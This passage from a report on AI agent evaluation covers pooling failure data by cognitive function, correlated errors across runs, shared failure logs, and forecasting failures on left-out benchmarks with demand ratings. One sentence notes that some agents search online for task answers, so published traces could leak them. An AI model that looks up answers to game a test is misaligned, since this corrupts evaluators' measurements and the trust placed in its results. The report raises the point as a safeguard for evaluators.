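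The two results are compatible, because much of the 0.930 comes from knowing which tasks are hard. Predicting each task's average success rate, with no information about the agent, gave 0.852. Ge and colleagues also warn that simple addition may stop working as developers train more models together with specialized scaffolds.

Recording every possible condition would be impractical. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* suggests finding the important ones by treating different prompts and settings as a sample and using a small number of runs to estimate how much performance varies between them. If rewording the instructions hardly changes the planning failure rate, the formula can omit the exact wording.

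### Why models are harder to pool than people

Data on AI agents become outdated much faster than data on human error, for which the NRC can still use records that are decades old. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

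If failures occur at a constant rate per hour of work, doubling the time horizon halves that rate. A rate measured a year ago would then be about ten times too high. This is a rough guide, since real failures may not occur at a constant rate.

Different functions may also improve at different speeds. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of AI capability have clearly accelerated, which seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. But it cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to verify. Execution errors such as malformed commands are easy to check automatically, unlike a poor interpretation of a contract. Developers could therefore have reduced execution failures much faster than failures of understanding. If so, old data would be misleading about which function is the main risk.

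Giving old data less weight doesn't fully correct for this. Suppose a new model's true planning failure rate is 2%, but the evaluator starts from the Beta(2, 28) prior. After 20 new plans, the estimate will average 4.8%, more than twice the true rate. Estimating a trend over time for each function would address the bias directly, if the data cover enough model generations.

Old data can still help estimate a new agent's ability. In another experiment, Ge and colleagues predicted the ability of 30 agents from the records of other agents that used the same model or the same scaffold. Before they tested an agent on any task, their estimates were about as accurate as estimates from ten randomly chosen tasks. The advantage of using old data disappeared once an agent had been tested on about 40 tasks. The method also needs earlier data on both the model and the scaffold, so it can't help with an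 entirely new model.

Shared faults also make AI data harder to pool. When one of twenty reactor operators makes a mistake, the others may not make the same one. Twenty runs of the same language model are more like one operator facing the same situation twenty times with no memory of the previous attempts.

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 20 times on each of ten planning problems and gets 200 plans. If the correlation between results on the same problem is 0.5, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5. The 200 plans then contain about as much information as 19 independent ones. For the same reason, the 20 invoice plans in the opening example should come from 20 different invoice problems.

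Shared faults also affect how evaluators should interpret a low failure rate. Suppose an agent misreads 2% of invoice totals and a second agent with the same error rate checks every reading. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.04% of invoices. If the checker is a copy that fails on exactly the same layouts, both will be wrong on 2%.

### Records that other evaluators can reuse

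Kapoor and colleagues published all their agent logs, which contain about 2.5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from language model calls. Producing the logs cost about $40,000, which other evaluators no longer have to spend. The logs include both successful and failed runs, so evaluators can use them to count opportunities for failure as well as failures.

Labelling the logs is now the larger job. AgentRx's annotators took about 22 minutes per run, and at that pace labelling all 21,730 runs would take almost 8,000 hours. Labelling 20 runs from each of the nine benchmarks would take 66 hours, which is feasible for a small team, but the sample would be too small to give precise rates in every domain.

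*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) also puts results from many sources into a common format, combining records from 17 agent benchmarks that cover 5,230 tasks and 497 combinations of model and scaffold. Each record covers one agent's attempt at one task and whether it succeeded. The records help measure overall ability, but they do not show which function failed. With an average of only 1.2 attempts per agent and task, they also show little about how much an agent's results vary between attempts.

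A shared record of failures by function would need one row for each opportunity, with at least these fields:

- the task, run and step, so that others can recognize repeated trials and duplicates
- the function, whether it failed, and a short description of the error
- whether the agent corrected the error
- the exact model and scaffold, and the date of the run
- the context factors
- each labeller's decision, including "undetermined"

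For an agent that paid a supplier the wrong amount, one row might read "step 5, perception, failed, read €8,410 as €8,140, not corrected." The other fields would record the invoice's format (a two-page text file), the model that read it, and the fact that both labellers agreed. A later evaluator could then separate text files from scanned invoices without opening the trace.

Rows for successful opportunities, which supply the denominator, can be much shorter, and software can create many of them.

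Publishing traces is also risky, because a trace of a successful run can contain the answer to the task and some agents look for answers online. Evaluators therefore need to keep the agents they test from accessing such traces.

### Forecasting a benchmark left out of the data

The decisive check on pooling is to leave out one benchmark, estimate failure rates from the others, and use those rates to predict failures on the omitted benchmark. The evaluator has to count the opportunities for failure in the new tasks and write down every prediction before looking at the results.

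Take the earlier example of an agent that failed on 30 of 200 tasks, each with one plan and ten tool calls, at rates of 7.5% per plan and 0.75% per call. The left-out benchmark has 100 tasks, each with one plan and 40 calls. On the most similar of the earlier benchmarks, the agent failed 24% of the time. The evaluator could make these predictions:

| Basis of the prediction | Predicted failures in 100 tasks |
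|---|---|
| Overall failure rate | 15 |
| Failure rate on the most similar benchmark | 24 |
| One error rate for every plan and call | 43 |
| Separate rates for planning and execution | 32 |

If the agent fails on 30 tasks, the separate rates give the best forecast. The row with one error rate is an important comparison because the new tasks are longer. Without that comparison, an evaluator might attribute an improvement to the functions when it came only from counting steps.

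One result like this isn't enough to tell which forecast is better. With 100 tasks, the random error is about five failures, so an outcome of 30 is consistent with a forecast of either 32 or 24. The evaluator should repeat the test with several agents, leaving out each benchmark in turn. The forecasts should also identify which tasks are likely to fail, because two methods can predict the same total even if one picks the wrong tasks.

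### Results on unseen benchmarks

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of this kind, though they rated the demands of questions instead of labelling failures. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating these demands. Eleven cover abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person to answer.

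GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A question about what one person believes another person knows might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Each question also had a nineteenth number for how hard its answer was to guess. On a sample of questions, the average agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and the consensus of five people was 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

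The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model, they trained a program to predict from the 19 numbers whether the model would answer a question correctly. They compared this program with one that used numerical summaries of the question's words and with a version of the language model LLaMA trained on the full text of the questions. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted toward the more accurate models.

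| Basis of the prediction | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Trained LLaMA | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Summaries of the words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Average accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On familiar benchmarks, the demand ratings predicted success no better than the trained LLaMA did. They predicted it better on unseen benchmarks, which is where an assessor needs the advantage. Their predicted probabilities were also closer to the actual success rates there, with an average gap of 3.7 percentage points compared with 12.1 for LLaMA.

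Average accuracy is a weak baseline because it assigns every question the same chance of success, so its AUROC must be 0.5. None of the baselines in the table uses a model's record on the most similar benchmark, so these results don't show whether demand ratings would beat that simpler method.

The forecasts also got worse for some of the strongest models. For GPT-4o, AUROC fell only from 0.882 on familiar benchmarks to 0.826 on unseen ones, but for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 it fell from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to having too few questions hard enough to challenge the best models. Current models are much stronger than o1, so the problem may be worse for them unless the collection includes harder questions.

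*ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the method of the same name, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. That number seems to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, which is not a percentage of correct predictions and applies to questions from familiar benchmarks.

#### What the additional tests found

In the supplement to their April 2026 *Nature* study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tested how much detail the predictions need. AUROC on unseen benchmarks was 0.747 with the original 19 numbers, 0.745 with 11 broad categories instead, and 0.742 with only six of the numbers. These small differences suggest that a short list of categories can be enough.

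The choice of categories still matters. The researchers also rated the questions with two other classification schemes, including Bloom's taxonomy of educational goals. With the same simple formula for turning ratings into predictions, both predicted success substantially less well than the 18 rubrics.

Some of the predictive power has little to do with cognitive abilities. The ratings for unusualness, length and difficulty of guessing alone gave an AUROC of 0.644 on unseen benchmarks. Evaluators who test failure rates by cognitive function as predictors should therefore check that these three features don't predict failures equally well on their own.

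The supplement also tests pooling across models directly. Zhou and colleagues trained one program on the answers of all 15 models, which gave it 15 times as much data, but its AUROC on unseen benchmarks was 0.735, slightly lower than with a separate program for each model. Each model already had more than 16,000 answers, so there was little need for data from the others. Shared faults may also have limited the gain. The supplement cites Siska and colleagues, who found that different models' results on the same questions are correlated, partly because the models have common points of failure.

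Zhou and colleagues prefer to estimate each model's abilities from its own answers. They argue that the population of AI models changes so quickly that researchers would have to reconsider any population-based result every year. Their method avoids that problem but needs thousands of answers per model, far more than most evaluators of agents can collect.

Later work has revised the rating scale. The original levels are meant to reflect how many people a group would need for at least one of them to probably answer correctly, but the people who take a particular test rarely represent the world's population. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) therefore uses language models to adjust human test results for the test-takers' backgrounds, then recalculates the difficulty levels. This could make levels from different tests more comparable, although it relies on a language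 model's estimate of how other people would have performed.

#### Tests with agents

Ge and colleagues made forecasts for coding agents similar to those Zhou and colleagues made for written questions. They trained their method on three benchmarks and predicted which tasks agents would complete on a fourth. A language model rated features of each task, such as how much specialist knowledge it needed. The AUROC was 0.696 when the fourth benchmark was SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 when it was GSO, where agents make programs run faster. Predictions from each model's overall success rate had lower AUROCs of 0.571 and 0.637.

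This is a clear gain over overall ability, but it is still well short of the roughly 0.91 reached by a version with data from all four benchmarks. The ratings also drew on reference solutions and test files, which someone assessing a new job would seldom have.

Hardy and colleagues checked their pooled rankings against four benchmarks they had left out. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau averaged 0.789 for the pooled estimates and 0.463 for a simple mean of scores. The pooled estimates did better on all four benchmarks, but each comparison included only 6 to 20 models, and the confidence intervals overlap.

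### Rating demands and labelling failures

A demand rating describes a task before anyone runs an agent on it, while a failure label describes what went wrong in a particular run. Suppose an invoice job has a high rating for attention and a moderate one for quantitative reasoning, and the agent pays the wrong amount. A data set like that of Zhou and colleagues would record the result only as a wrong answer. A program trained on many such results could learn that agents often fail at jobs with high attention ratings, but not whether this agent misread the total or mistook a difference for a discount. A failure label records which error the agent made, and it can also record errors that the agent corrected.

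Demand ratings are available even for tasks no agent has tried. They also take less human work, because a language model can rate thousands of tasks without anybody reading a trace. But the 18 rubrics have no category for execution (carrying out an action) or coordination (fitting work together with other agents), so these would have to be added.

Failure rates for a cognitive function also need a measure of task difficulty. According to Microsoft's summary, the same model can score above 90% on reasoning tests with low demands and below 15% on more demanding ones. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about whether AI can reason to such differences in difficulty. An evaluator who averaged failures of understanding across easy and hard tasks would get a rate that is accurate for neither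 group.

The two methods could be combined. For a new invoice job, an evaluator could count the readings, conclusions, plans and actions it requires, then rate the difficulty of each. The evaluator would add these ratings to the hierarchical formula as context factors and use labelled failures from earlier tasks to estimate how strongly difficulty affects each function. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Ge and colleagues labelled failures by function, so we can't tell from their results whether the extra work would improve the forecasts.

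Evaluators should also compare the result with cheaper methods. *PACE* (2026) predicts agents' benchmark results from simpler tests that require some of the same capabilities. For example, fixing software bugs requires planning, writing code and checking it, and ordinary question-and-answer tests can measure all three at much lower cost. If such tests predict failures on a left-out benchmark as accurately as function failure rates do, evaluators who only need a forecast need not spend hours reading traces.
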